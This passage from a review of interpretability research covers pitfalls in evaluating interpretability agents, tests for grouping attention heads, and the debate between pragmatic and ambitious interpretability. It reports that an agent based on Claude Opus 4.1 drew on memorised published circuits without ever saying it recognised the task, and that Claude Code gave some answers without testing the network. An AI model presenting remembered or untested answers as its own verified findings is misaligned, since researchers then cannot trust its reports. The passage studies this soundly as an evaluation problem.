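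A description can also be correct without having been tested. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without requiring it to follow their procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as the structured agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone. In the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network, so those answers are evidence only about the behaviour.

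Comparing agents' explanations with published ones creates further problems, because the model may have memorised the published ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) that explained circuits from six earlier studies. Its explanations agreed with the published ones fairly often. But when the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed the classes of heads and their functions from memory. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task.

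To test how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly fell until shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. The agent was therefore using the experimental results, but its accuracy with less shuffled data could have come from memory or from patterns still visible in the mixture.

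Published explanations can also be wrong. Earlier research labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's explanation contradicted that label. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A grader that treats the published label as correct would penalise the agent for contradicting it.

The researchers also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same role, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used the size of the change to score how well the heads were grouped, from −1 to 1. On the indirect-object task, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. This test can show that heads belong together, but not that the description of what they do is right.

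### Whether a partial explanation is enough

Some researchers doubt that complete explanations are worth pursuing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that researchers should start from a concrete safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and use the simplest method that works. By this standard, a probe that reliably detects harmful requests is a success even if nobody knows how the model computes the signal the probe reads.

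Leo Gao defended the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month. Gao argued that this aim is still realistic, that researchers can measure progress by finding simpler circuits that still match the model, and that methods based on understanding are more likely to keep working as models change.

The two positions partly concern different uses of an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to monitor or steer a model may need less precision than someone who must guarantee its safety. For detection, the evidence favours Nanda and colleagues, since Shone and Dunlap found that classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than interpretable neurons.

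Knowing a mechanism is more useful for predicting failures that nobody has tested for, as the bracket-counting circuit showed. But such predictions do not always require a complete explanation. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of error in CodeLlama-13B after finding how it marks removed objects, although they had not found the circuit that uses the mark.

The case for a complete explanation is strongest when someone needs to know that a model has no other serious failures. A partial explanation can reveal one failure but can't rule out others in the parts it leaves out. Compact proofs can rule out failures of the property they cover, but so far only for very small networks, and in the permutation experiments for only about half of the networks. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in large models have one main function, one obstacle to Gao's aim is smaller than it seemed. But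 small errors in the descriptions of hundreds of thousands of neurons would still accumulate in any proof based on them.
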